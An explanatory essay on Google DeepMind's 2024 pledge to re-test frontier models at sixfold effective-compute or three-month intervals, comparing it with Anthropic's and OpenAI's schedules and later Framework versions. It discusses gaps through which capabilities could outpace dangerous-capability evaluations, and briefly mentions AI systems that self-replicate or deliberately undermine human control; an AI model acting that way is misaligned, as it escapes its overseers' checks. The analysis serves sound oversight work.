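# Google DeepMind's 2024 pledge on how often to re-test its frontier models

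## What Google DeepMind promised and how the schedule was meant to work

Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, published version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. The Framework sets out how the laboratory intends to detect and handle severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published comparable policies. Under all three, the developer is meant to decide in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, test for them as its models improve, and have safeguards ready by the time a model acquires them.

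Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* centres on seven Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. The CCLs cover four domains: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, and machine learning research and development. At the autonomy level, for instance, a model could acquire resources without help and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. At the lower of the two machine learning levels, a model could significantly speed up research at a leading AI laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* that all of these risks were beyond the reach of the models of the time. The company aimed to implement the Framework by early 2025.

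### The wording of the pledge

Google DeepMind set out the testing schedule in one sentence. It was "aiming to" test its models each time their effective compute had grown sixfold, and also after every "3 months of fine-tuning progress". Effective compute is a measure of how far a model has advanced, and fine-tuning is the further training a model gets after its main training run. The tests are "early warning evaluations", which should give a signal some way before a model reaches a CCL. Version 1.0 calls that signal a "pass", which is confusing because a model that passes has done well at something dangerous. "Alert threshold" is a clearer name for it.

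Google DeepMind wrote that it was "aiming to" meet the two numbers, so it could miss them without breaking any rule. Retellings have dropped that wording and turned the numbers into a minimum frequency. The sentences around the pledge also describe future work, saying that Google DeepMind "will define" the early warning evaluations and "will design" them to leave an adequate margin. The company already had a suite of dangerous-capability tests, which Dragan and colleagues mention in their announcement, but it had not yet set the alert thresholds for the individual CCLs. Dragan and colleagues leave out both numbers and promise only that the company will test often enough to have notice before a model reaches a CCL.

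A day later, Zach Stein-Perlman, who reviews AI companies' safety policies, made the missing commitment his main complaint. Stein-Perlman (2024) pointed out in *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* that the document often uses the word "aim" but never "commit". He found the details on testing reasonable but thought a plan without commitments should not earn the company much credit. He also thought most of the Framework was too vague to commit to, because it doesn't tie particular safeguards to particular test results. In his view, though, the company could have committed to regular testing.

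A Google DeepMind employee answered in the comments. Stein-Perlman refers to him as "Rohin" and as a senior member of staff, and the Framework's acknowledgements list Rohin Shah among its developers. He wrote that the company preferred to try the Framework out for a while and fix problems first, since the science was young and best practice would change. He added that the company was running such tests anyway, and pointed to the results in its technical report on Gemini 1.5. This is a fair defence of caution about promises, but it concedes the criticism of this one. Shah's scepticism about commitments seems to have grown since. In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, recorded in December 2025, he argued that the safety community should stop pursuing commitments and pre-deployment evaluations. Version 2.0 of the Framework, which replaced version 1.0 on 4 February 2025, had already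 dropped the sixfold and three-month figures (Google DeepMind, 2025).

### Sixfold effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is a poor gauge of progress on its own because researchers keep finding ways to train better models with the same number of operations. Effective compute also accounts for these improvements. Google DeepMind defined it in a footnote as a measure of a model's performance that uses scaling laws to combine model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute in a single number. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to earlier training runs, that relate a model's prediction error to the size of the run. A developer can use them to estimate how large a run the old training method would have needed to match the new model. If a new run uses twice as many operations and the new method is three times as efficient,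 effective compute has risen sixfold.

The footnote also estimates that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times larger. Google DeepMind did not show its working, but the upper figure can be derived by assuming that the developer increases training data in proportion to model size. Training compute grows roughly with the product of the two, so it would grow with the square of model size, and the square root of 6 is 2.45. The lower figure would fit a case in which better algorithms account for part of the increase. A model twice as large, trained on twice the data, takes four times the compute, and a training method 1.5 times as efficient brings the total increase to sixfold.

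Google DeepMind published no formula for effective compute and named no reference model, so nobody outside the company could work out when a sixfold increase had occurred. The term is also ambiguous. The footnote calls effective compute a measure of performance, which suggests that anything that makes a model better should count. A year later, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), written by a large group of the company's researchers, used the term more narrowly, describing it in passing as a quantity of compute adjusted for the growing efficiency of software. If a model gets better because it was given a web browser, its performance has clearly improved, but it is much less clear whether its effective compute has increased.

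### Three months of fine-tuning progress

Fine-tuning presumably got its own trigger because it can add a lot of capability with very little compute, as Shah and colleagues say about post-training generally. A developer who tracked only the size of training runs would miss those gains.

The phrase "3 months of fine-tuning progress" is ambiguous. It could mean that a test is due three months after the last one, whatever has happened in between. It could also mean the amount of improvement a team would normally make in three months, in which case a new test might be due after two productive weeks. Under the first reading, anyone can check the schedule with a calendar. The second follows the risk more closely, but it requires a measure of normal progress, which version 1.0 doesn't provide.

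Google DeepMind also did not specify when the three months start. A laboratory usually develops several models from one base model at once, so the period might run from the last test of the particular model being tested, the last test of any of them, or the end of the main training run. Another commenter under Stein-Perlman's post wrote that compliance could be quite difficult when several large teams and dozens of projects are fine-tuning highly capable models.

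The sixfold trigger has a baseline problem too, and it matters more here because a single training run can cover far more than a sixfold increase. Each GPT model before GPT-5 was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. A hundredfold increase contains two complete sixfold steps and most of a third, so a developer that tested only finished models would have missed two scheduled rounds. Read literally, "every 6x" calls for tests partway through such a run, though Google DeepMind did not spell this out. Evaluators would have to fine-tune a copy of the unfinished model and build scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps) before they could learn much, because under version 1.0 a model's capabilities include whatever foreseeable fine-tuning and scaffolding would add.

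Stein-Perlman noticed that version 1.0 has no provision for testing a model after release, when better prompts and scaffolding can make it more capable. A Google DeepMind employee replied that this was "just poor wording on our part" and that the three-month trigger was supposed to cover such testing. Users may get steadily better at using a released model even if the developer does no more fine-tuning, so for released models, at least, the trigger makes most sense as three months of elapsed time. But the clarification exists only as a forum comment. The same employee explained that "deployment" in the Framework means external deployment unless otherwise stated, so it is unclear whether the quarterly test would cover a model that only the company's staff use and that nobody is fine-tuning any more.

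### The safety buffer

Shah and colleagues point out that a developer can't run evaluations constantly, yet must not let a model cross a capability threshold without the right safeguards. Developers therefore set an alert threshold that a model will reach earlier, leaving a safety margin measured in effective compute or months. The margin must be large enough that nothing disastrous can happen between tests.

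In version 1.0, the margin is the same size as the interval. Google DeepMind said it would use early warning evaluations that it was confident a model would pass before coming within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a CCL.

Suppose that a CCL lies at 60 units of effective compute. The alert then has to trigger by 10 units, since a sixfold increase from there reaches 60. A model tested at 9 units triggers no alert, so the developer continues, and the next test is due by 54 units. The alert triggers then, while the model is still below the CCL. Any model that doesn't trigger the alert has less than a sixth of the CCL's effective compute, so it will still be below the CCL when the next test is due.

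If the developer skips the test at 54, the next one is due at 324, long after the model has passed the CCL. Skipping one test would have been harmless only if the model had been below about 1.7 units at its last test, because two sixfold steps amount to 36-fold growth. A test can also come too late if it is delayed until the model has grown sevenfold, from 9 units to 63. The buffer therefore depends on the schedule, and a developer that tests less often needs a wider buffer. That makes it awkward that a later version of the Framework still refers to a safety buffer without describing it or what determines how often tests are run, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out.

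Even when every test happens on time, the buffer ensures only that a test comes before the model reaches the CCL. It may not leave enough time to prepare safeguards, which Shah and colleagues describe as the purpose of such margins. In the example, the alert comes at 54 units, and another 11 per cent of growth takes the model to the CCL. With this worst-case timing, Google DeepMind would rely on a separate provision in version 1.0. If a model reached the alert threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would put further deployment or development on hold, or adopt additional protocols, such as more precise tests for the CCL in question.

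### What the buffer takes for granted

The example puts the CCL at 60 units of effective compute, but in reality nobody knows where a CCL lies on that scale. Evaluators have to devise easier tasks that they judge any model within a factor of six of the CCL would succeed at, then test which of them a model can do. Stein-Perlman complained that version 1.0 has nothing on how the company would turn the CCLs into concrete warning signs. Google DeepMind listed forecasting CCLs and finding better ways to draw out a model's full abilities as future work.

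The judgement also depends on capabilities growing fairly smoothly, which Shah and colleagues call "approximate continuity" and defend at length. They cite Owen, who predicted scores on broad benchmarks across a tenfold increase in compute to within 20 percentage points. They also searched the literature for tasks on which a model went from guessing to more than 90 per cent correct in one step. They found only a few, and the two they describe (GPT-3 on a set of maths word problems and GPT-4 on a test called Hindsight Neglect) came with roughly a tenfold increase in training compute or more. A sixfold interval is somewhat smaller than that, so the evidence gives moderate support to the compute trigger. It is less reassuring for tests of dangerous capabilities, which usually consist of quite specific tasks, because Shah and colleagues grant that performance on individual tasks is often unpredictable.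 They write that the margin has to be wider when improvements are less predictable.

They state that the assumption concerns inputs such as compute, data and research effort. They do not assume steady progress per month, because AI systems might come to speed up AI research. This is a problem for the three-month trigger if it means three calendar months. Suppose a model reaches the lower machine learning CCL and triples the pace of algorithmic progress. If fine-tuning methods speed up as much as everything else, three months now contain nine months of progress at the old rate, and a buffer built for three is far too small. The sixfold trigger adjusts automatically, because algorithmic progress counts towards effective compute and so brings the next test forward.

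Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, doubt the whole approach. Their paper *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) discusses safety buffers in general, names Google DeepMind's, and describes two ways they can fail. The gap between the warning signs and the dangerous capability may be smaller than the developer expected, so that the model crosses it before the next test. Or the warning signs may appear with the capability or after it. More frequent tests and a wider buffer help with the first problem, but no testing schedule helps with the second. Barnett and Thiergart's case is mostly conceptual, and they don't estimate how often warning signs fail to come first. Shah and colleagues can cite a record of past models, but it covers ordinary benchmarks, and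 nobody has yet observed many dangerous capabilities emerge.

### Progress that slips between the triggers

Version 1.0 treats its two triggers separately, but a developer can both scale up and fine-tune a model between tests. In the example of the model at 9 units, the developer might scale it up fivefold, to 45 units, and then fine-tune it for two and a half months. Neither step reaches its trigger, which is sixfold for scaling and three months for fine-tuning. But if the fine-tuning is worth a further factor of 1.8, the model is at the equivalent of 81 units and has passed the CCL at 60 without a test falling due.

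Google DeepMind could reply that if effective compute really measures performance, gains from fine-tuning count towards the sixfold limit and a test comes due in time, although the separate fine-tuning trigger then looks redundant. It could also reply that the tests should already allow for foreseeable fine-tuning, so the 9 units may include much of the later gain, leaving only the unforeseen part uncovered. A better fix would be to require a test when the fractions used of the two allowances add up to 100 per cent. A fivefold increase in effective compute uses about 90 per cent of the sixfold allowance (on a logarithmic scale, where equal multiples count equally), and two and a half months of fine-tuning use 83 per cent of the three-month allowance. This rule would therefore have required a test well before the model reached the CCL.

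When Google DeepMind chose these numbers, larger training runs were the obvious route to better models. They now compete with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the ones it gets right, and with letting models reason for longer before they answer. GPT-5 is the clearest example. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* (September 2025), Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, and attributed the drop to OpenAI's focus on scaling up post-training. This outside estimate excludes experiments, and Epoch AI thought GPT-5 probably took more compute in total once they were included. Under a sixfold trigger that counted only the raw compute of final runs, GPT-5 would have been a step backwards. Whether it was a step forwards in effective compute depends on whether better post-training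 counts as algorithmic progress. If it doesn't, re-testing would depend entirely on the three-month trigger, whose unit and baseline are undefined.

Tools and scaffolding can raise a model's abilities without further training. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test in which models try to exploit buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. GPT-4 Turbo at first managed 5 per cent of them. With new scaffolding from a project called Naptime, the same model managed 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Its effective compute, in the narrow sense, had not changed. Results like this are also a reason to doubt a test that raises no alert. Suppose the model from the example is really at 12 units and ought to raise the alert, but doesn't because the evaluators use weak scaffolding. The next test is then due at 72 units, beyond the CCL.

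Version 1.0 rightly tells evaluators to allow for foreseeable scaffolding, but Shah and colleagues call it an open question how much effort a dangerous capability test deserves, since there is always some further way to improve a model's score. They also describe a case that neither trigger handles well. A developer can choose when to adopt its own new techniques, but if somebody outside the company finds one that works through the public interface, users of a released model suddenly gain capabilities that no safety test has covered. Under version 1.0's schedule, Google DeepMind might not test for them until the next three-month round.

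## How the schedule compared with those of Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI also tied their tests to growth in effective compute, but at smaller multiples than Google DeepMind's six. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (August 2024) groups passages from the three policies under shared headings, including one for the timing and frequency of evaluations. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had advised two of the three companies. Google DeepMind thanked it in version 1.0 for its expertise, and Anthropic credited ARC Evals, as METR was then called, with the framework that inspired its own policy.

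The triggers in force in August 2024 were as follows.

| Policy | Compute trigger | Time trigger | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 1.0 | Every sixfold increase | Every three months of fine-tuning progress | "aiming to" |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 1.0 | Every fourfold increase, including during training | Every three months | "will" |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, first version | Any increase of more than twofold, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | No interval; testing "continually" | "will" |

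### METR's summary and the companies' wording

METR wrote that all three frameworks "require" evaluations whenever effective compute has increased significantly, and also at regular intervals, to catch gains from fine-tuning and from better ways of drawing out a model's abilities. Of the passages it quotes, only Anthropic's fits that description. Google DeepMind stated only an aim, and OpenAI promised to test as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability. OpenAI's promise is arguably stricter than a fixed schedule, but nobody could show that a test was late because it set no interval.

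The slip is small, and METR was more careful elsewhere in the same document, describing several other elements as "intentions". But anyone who relied on the summary would have taken Google DeepMind's pledge for a rule. The sentence remained in the November 2024 edition. By March 2025 METR had removed it and described the section as covering "concrete timelines", which was no more accurate, because Google DeepMind's new version had no numbers.

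### Why the multiples are only roughly comparable

The sixfold, fourfold and twofold figures are not directly comparable, because the companies did not define effective compute in the same way. Google DeepMind called it a measure of a model's performance. Anthropic's definition, as METR quotes it, was roughly the compute it would have taken to train the model without any improvements in pretraining (the main training run) or fine-tuning. Anthropic tracked this through measures such as cross-entropy loss, which is how badly a model predicts test data. OpenAI gave no definition in the passage METR quotes.

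The comparison depends most on whether fine-tuning counts toward effective compute. Suppose a company trains a new model with three times the compute of the last one and a pretraining method 1.2 times as efficient, then adds fine-tuning improvements worth another factor of two. Effective compute has risen 7.2-fold if fine-tuning counts, which is past Google DeepMind's limit of six, but 3.6-fold if it doesn't, which is under Anthropic's limit of four. If only Google DeepMind's rule counted fine-tuning, it would therefore require a re-test before Anthropic's, despite its larger multiple.

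Anthropic seems to have changed what its own multiple covers. Its 2023 definition mentions fine-tuning techniques, but the blog post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the October 2024 revision, notes that the revised fourfold trigger excludes post-training. The original definition was also awkward, because cross-entropy loss is a poor guide to whether fine-tuning has improved skills such as tool use.

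### The multiples in months

With those reservations, the multiples can still be turned into time. If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, a multiple *m* takes

t = ln(m) / ln(g)

years. Three growth rates give these intervals, in months:

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Sixfold (Google DeepMind) | Fourfold (Anthropic) | Twofold (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 9.8 | 7.6 | 3.8 |
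| 15-fold | 7.9 | 6.1 | 3.1 |
| 30-fold | 6.3 | 4.9 | 2.4 |

The ninefold rate comes from a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which multiplies a threefold increase in compute by a threefold improvement in algorithms. Anthropic meant it as an illustration, not an estimate. The fifteenfold rate assumes compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, and the thirtyfold rate is double that. None of the three is a measurement, and the true rate for a particular company could lie outside this range.

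Raising the assumed growth rate from ninefold to thirtyfold shortens the sixfold interval by only about a third, and it doesn't change the ratios between the columns. At any growth rate, a sixfold increase takes about 1.3 times as long as a fourfold one and 2.6 times as long as a twofold one, provided the companies measure the same thing. On compute, then, Google DeepMind's schedule was fairly close to Anthropic's and much looser than OpenAI's.

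All the figures for Google DeepMind and Anthropic are longer than three months. If Google DeepMind meant three calendar months, a laboratory whose models improved smoothly would reach the time trigger before the sixfold trigger unless its effective compute grew more than 1,296-fold a year (six to the fourth power). It would reach Anthropic's fourfold trigger within three months only if growth exceeded 256-fold a year. At fifteenfold annual growth, effective compute roughly doubles in three months, so a company that tested every quarter would test about as often as it would under OpenAI's twofold trigger.

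Progress is uneven, though, and the compute triggers matter most within a single large training run. If a run used a hundred times the effective compute of the last model tested, and lasted 90 days at a constant pace with no change of method, a sixfold schedule would require tests on about days 5 and 32. A fourfold schedule would require tests on about days 4, 14 and 58. A twofold schedule would require six tests, the last also on about day 58. After day 32, a developer on the sixfold schedule could finish the run without another test while the compute spent on the model nearly tripled.

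Unlike Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote explicitly that they would test during training. Anthropic explained that such tests are hard to trust because an unfinished model has not been through all of its fine-tuning, and its performance may not rise in step with compute in the middle of a run. It therefore promised to fine-tune models partway through training before testing them, and considered doing the full fine-tuning at higher safety levels. A developer on a twofold schedule would have to repeat that work many times in a run of this size, or settle for lighter tests.

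### What a wider interval costs

A developer that tests at wide intervals may find out late that a model is nearing a dangerous level, and how late also depends on the safety buffer. If the buffer is a factor of *B* and the interval a factor of *I*, the model can still grow by a factor of at least *B*/*I* after the test that raises the alert before it reaches the dangerous level. Google DeepMind set both at six, so *B*/*I* was one and the schedule guaranteed no room for growth. According to the changelog in Anthropic's current policy, the company's first policy combined a fourfold interval with a sixfold buffer, which guaranteed room for growth by a factor of 1.5.

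In the earlier example, the dangerous level is 60 units of effective compute and the alert triggers at 10 or more. After a test at 9 units, the next test is due by 54 units under Google DeepMind's schedule but by 36 under Anthropic's. At fifteenfold yearly growth, the model would take about two weeks to get from 54 units to 60, but nearly ten weeks from 36. In the worst case, where the last test comes just short of 10 units, Google DeepMind would get no notice before the model reached the dangerous level, while Anthropic would get about eight weeks.

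Google DeepMind could have matched those eight weeks without testing more often by widening its buffer from sixfold to ninefold. The alert would then trigger at about 6.7 units. This works as long as evaluators can judge from a model's results how far it is from the dangerous level, which gets harder as the distance grows. They have to use easier tasks that are less closely related to the real danger, and they will raise more alerts about models that turn out to be harmless. The company then either prepares expensive safeguards early or learns to discount the alerts. A larger buffer is a good substitute for frequent testing only when capabilities grow predictably.

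It also can't supply the extra data that frequent tests provide. Over a 36-fold increase, a developer on a sixfold schedule gets two new results and one on a twofold schedule gets five, which makes a trend much easier to spot. OpenAI needed the extra data more than the others did because, in the passages that METR quotes, it set no numerical buffer and relied partly on forecasts, promising adequate safeguards if it reached, or expected to reach, "critical" risk. With a twofold interval, a threefold buffer would have guaranteed the same notice as Anthropic's scheme, so OpenAI could have used tests much closer to the capability it was worried about.

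All of this favours short intervals, and leaves out what the testing itself costs. Anthropic's experience suggests that the cost was considerable.

### How the other triggers changed

In late 2023 Anthropic described frequent testing along the compute curve as one of the two major components of its policy. The version that took effect on 15 October 2024 kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the testing interval from three months to six. According to the changelog, the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods. A quarterly schedule was evidently hard to keep up without making the tests worse. This is useful evidence about Google DeepMind's pledge, because it set the same interval and Google DeepMind was not due to implement its Framework until early 2025.

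Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in the same revision and replaced it with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's results. It still thought a precise buffer was worth aiming for, but considered the science of evaluations too immature for it to predict the right size with confidence. If that was true at Anthropic, it is hard to see how Google DeepMind could have been "confident", in the word of version 1.0, about which evaluations a model would pass before coming within a factor of six of a CCL.

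The revised procedure had two stages, as passages quoted by METR in March 2025 show. Anthropic would first make a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. A model qualified if its effective compute had increased at least fourfold, judged by automated tests in risk-relevant domains, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Anthropic measured the six months in calendar time because it had no metric for the effect of those improvements. This resolves the ambiguity in Google DeepMind's "3 months of fine-tuning progress", but it ignores how fast the improvements come. A model below both limits needed no further testing unless the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decided otherwise.

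*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* accepts a six-month interval for now but argues that it won't remain adequate. Once models are closer to being dangerous and progress is faster, a test passed within the last six months will be a weak reason for confidence, and it would be better to test the final model before deployment. The post concedes that such tests delay releases and give laboratories a reason to rush the tests. The objection has some force even without faster progress, since effective compute growing fifteenfold a year nearly quadruples in six months.

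Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, keeps a calendar limit but has no compute multiple that triggers a test. Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, with capability evaluations for all publicly deployed models and for internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Between reports, it will publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It will do the same within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. The "significantly" standard leaves far more to Anthropic's judgement than the earlier fourfold trigger did, though that trigger depended on a measure that only Anthropic could calculate.

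OpenAI had never set a fixed interval, and it has since dropped its twofold compute trigger. The trigger was still in force when METR published its March 2025 edition, but by December 2025 METR was quoting OpenAI's second Preparedness Framework, whose passage on timing has neither a multiple nor a period. The occasions it lists for applying the framework include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier (even if only staff use it), and significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as letting users fine-tune it. A compute trigger would miss some of these cases. The list also includes incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", which is rather circular, because a developer has to run some kind of test to discover that an increase was unexpected. OpenAI promises to assess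 intermediate versions of a model during development only if its own forecasts justify doing so.

Two companies outside the original three also adopted fixed periods. Naver, a South Korean internet company, aimed to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold, with the amount of computing as a possible indicator. Google DeepMind used the same two numbers, but Naver specified that the quarter is a calendar quarter and that whichever trigger comes first applies. Microsoft allowed at most six months between preliminary assessments of models covered by its framework, to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. It also planned assessments during and after pretraining and before deployment. A model that shows frontier capabilities then gets a deeper assessment.

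In December 2025, METR counted nine of the twelve published policies as covering how often to run evaluations. In the passages it quotes, only Anthropic, Naver and Microsoft specify a number of months, and only Anthropic and Naver specify a multiple. Anthropic has since dropped its multiple. Unless Naver, which was not in METR's original comparison, has also revised its policy, it still uses the sixfold trigger.

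## What later versions put in place of the numbers

Version 2.0 of the Framework replaced the sixfold and three-month figures with the word "regularly". Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it intended to evaluate its most powerful models regularly to check whether they were approaching a CCL, and to evaluate any of them that might show "an exceptional increase in capabilities over previous models". "Intend" is about as weak as "aiming to", so the company's obligation changed little, but outsiders lost the only figures they could have held it to. Version 2.0 added that the company would assess such capabilities before and during training "where appropriate", which version 1.0 had left readers to infer.

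Dropping the interval also made the safety buffer hard to determine, because its right size depends on how far a model could advance before the next test. Google DeepMind may well have used a figure internally, but it published neither the buffer nor the interval. It reserved the option of testing more often or moving the threshold if progress became so fast that the buffer no longer seemed adequate.

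### Version 3.0 ties testing to releases

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0*, published on 22 September 2025, also dropped the word "regularly". Google now conducts a risk assessment "for the first external deployment of a new frontier AI model" and another for a later version with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", until it retires the model or deploys a more capable one. Google runs general capability evaluations, for example when a training run ends, to find out whether a version qualifies.

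This language is firmer than before, because "We conduct" describes a practice, whereas the two earlier versions stated an aim and an intention. But Google added that it need not repeat steps of the assessment where an earlier one is "still appropriate". And once a better model is out, the clause no longer calls for new assessments of the old model, even if millions of people still use it and the company is still updating it.

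The provision for late alerts also changed. Under version 2.0, a response plan could involve halting deployment or further development until adequate safeguards were available. The passage on response plans in version 3.0 omits that option, though a halt may be implied because Google still sets conditions for accepting the risk of a model that has reached a CCL.

### Version 3.1 adds a lighter check and a second condition

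Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), dated 17 April, is the latest version on record. It was still the newest edition Google DeepMind listed on 23 September, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+* (2026). Google's October *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against both CCLs and Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), the lower thresholds that version 3.1 introduced for significant but not severe harm.

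The full test now has a name, the critical capability assessment, and Google conducts it "prior to" the first external deployment of a new frontier model. Version 3.0 had said only "for", which left open whether the assessment had to be finished before release. For later versions of the same model there are two stages:

1. When a post-training run ends, Google carries out a "material capability change assessment" on various checkpoints (saved copies of the model). It looks at such things as the model's size, origin and scores on general benchmarks, and may add quick versions of the early warning evaluations.
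2. Google then conducts a new critical capability assessment only if the model has materially improved and Google believes the improvement "could materially undermine the justification" for accepting the model's risks.

The first stage sets a clear baseline, which solves a problem that version 1.0 left open. Google compares each new version with the last checkpoint that had a full assessment, so several small updates can add up to a material change even if none is material by itself.

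The second stage makes a full test easier to avoid. Version 3.0 called for re-testing after any material improvement because the improvement might have undermined the earlier justification. Under version 3.1, Google must also believe that the improvement may have done so. Rijo counts the added detail on risk management among the editorial changes, and the change log describes it similarly, but the new condition is part of that detail and affects when a test is due. The practical difference may be small because version 3.0 already let Google reuse an assessment that was still appropriate.

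The glossary defines a material capability increase as one that could undermine the justification, and gives the example of a new version that reaches a CCL the previous one had not. Evaluators would normally learn this from the full assessment, so using it to decide whether to do one is circular. The quick early warning tests offer a way around this, but Google says only that it "may" run them.

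Google also changed what can happen after an alert. If a model crosses the alert threshold but Google judges that its risks remain acceptable and that it is still distant from the CCL, the response plan may include updating the threshold. That is reasonable if the first threshold was badly placed, which is likely enough given how new the science is, but it also lets Google respond to a warning by changing the threshold for the next one. The glossary places alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than the CCLs, which seems to mean a smaller gap than a factor of six.

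### The low-risk exception and the yearly review

A footnote in version 3.1 lets Google skip the critical capability assessment for low-risk external deployments, such as a release to a small number of trusted testers. The responsible governance body must first decide that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a TCL or CCL. This is sensible for a release to a few vetted partners, who may find problems that the company's own staff miss. But it means that a model's first external deployment, the clearest trigger for testing in the document, can now happen without the assessment.

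Gemini 4 Carbon is the kind of release that might qualify for the exception. Google first gave it to a select group of cyber defence companies on 28 October 2026 (The Indian Express, *What is Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's new AI model*), then released it generally thirteen days later, on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). These dates show that there can be a gap between a model's first outside use and its public launch, but they aren't evidence that Google used the exception.

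Version 3.1 also provides for a review of the whole Framework at least once a year, or sooner if Google has reasonable grounds to believe that the Framework's adequacy, or Google's adherence to it, has been materially undermined. Google assesses both adequacy and adherence in the review, and its corporate governance bodies then look at the result. Version 3.0 had the same procedure but said that Google would "update" the Framework yearly rather than "review" it. The annual check on adherence is a real addition to a policy that began as a list of aims, but the section that sets it up doesn't promise to publish the findings.

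### One update under four versions

Suppose Google has fully tested and released a model. It accepted the risk partly because the model solved only 3 of 12 difficult hacking tasks. Two months later, further post-training has made the model much better at coding and doubled its effective compute on the broadest definition. Google wants to release the update publicly.

Under version 1.0, no test is due yet, because the update comes two months after the last test and uses twice the effective compute, while the thresholds are three months and sixfold. If the three months are calendar months, the update could be in public use for a month before the next test. Under version 2.0, a test is due if the improvement is "exceptional" or if testing "regularly" means testing that month, and no outsider could tell whether it does. Under version 3.0, a large gain in coding is surely a material increase in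 performance, so Google would conduct a further risk assessment, perhaps reusing parts of the old one.

Under version 3.1, the end of the post-training run triggers the lighter check, which detects the gain in coding. Google then has to decide whether its earlier reasoning still holds. If it reruns the hacking tasks and the model solves 4 of 12, it could release the update without a full assessment. If the model solves 9, the earlier reasoning no longer holds and a full assessment is due.

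Small changes to the case reverse the ranking:

| Version | Update after four months with almost no improvement | New model with eight times the effective compute, used only by staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Test due at three months | Test due at sixfold growth |
| 2.0 | Unclear | Due if the jump is exceptional |
| 3.0 | No new assessment | No fixed point before external release |
| 3.1 | Lighter check only | No fixed point before external release |

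The staff-only model is the more worrying of the two, because Google guarantees a full assessment only when it releases a model externally. Before then, someone could steal the model's weights, and Google could already be using the model to speed up its own AI research, which is the danger that the machine learning CCLs describe. In version 3.1, Google says it runs its risk management process throughout development "as appropriate". It also requires a review before high-risk internal uses of a model that has reached a TCL or CCL, but it must first know that the model has reached one. The sixfold trigger in version 1.0 applied whether or not Google released the model.

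### Google's stated reasons

None of Google's announcements explains why the company removed the numbers. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) lists recommended security levels, a more consistent procedure for deployment safeguards, and an approach to AI systems that deliberately undermine human control as the three key changes in version 2.0, but doesn't mention test intervals. The company reported that it had already applied the Framework to models such as Gemini 2.0. It may have learned something about the schedule in doing so, but it didn't report any such lessons.

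Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that version 3.0 incorporated lessons from implementing earlier versions, but did not identify any about timing. The change log in version 3.1 lists six changes made in that version, but for versions 2.0 and 3.0 it gives only dates.

Google has not said why it dropped the numbers, so the two plausible reasons given here are guesses. One is that frequent rounds of testing get in the way of developing better tests, which is why Anthropic had lengthened its own three-month interval less than four months before version 2.0 appeared. The other is that effective compute was becoming harder to interpret as more of the progress came from post-training.

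### Fixed intervals against event-based triggers

The argument for Google's change is that danger comes from what a model can do, which an event-based trigger tracks more directly than a calendar or a count of compute. Under versions 3.0 and 3.1, the coding update would trigger testing a month earlier than under version 1.0. Evaluators would also avoid a full round of tests on a model that has barely changed, leaving more time to test models that have changed substantially.

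Version 1.0 was arguably hard to check too, since only Google DeepMind could calculate effective compute. The later rule is easier to monitor for new public models, because launch dates are public and, under version 3.1, a full assessment should come before each launch, apart from the low-risk exception. Version 1.0 did not tie its tests to launches.

The problems arise after a model launches, because words like "meaningful" and "material" have no published thresholds and the company applying them wants to release the update. Whether a release counts as a new model or a later version of an old one also depends on whether its base capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run, which outsiders usually can't see. If Google releases an update without a full assessment, outsiders can't tell whether it soundly judged that none was needed or overlooked it. With fixed testing dates,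 they could at least ask why one was missed.

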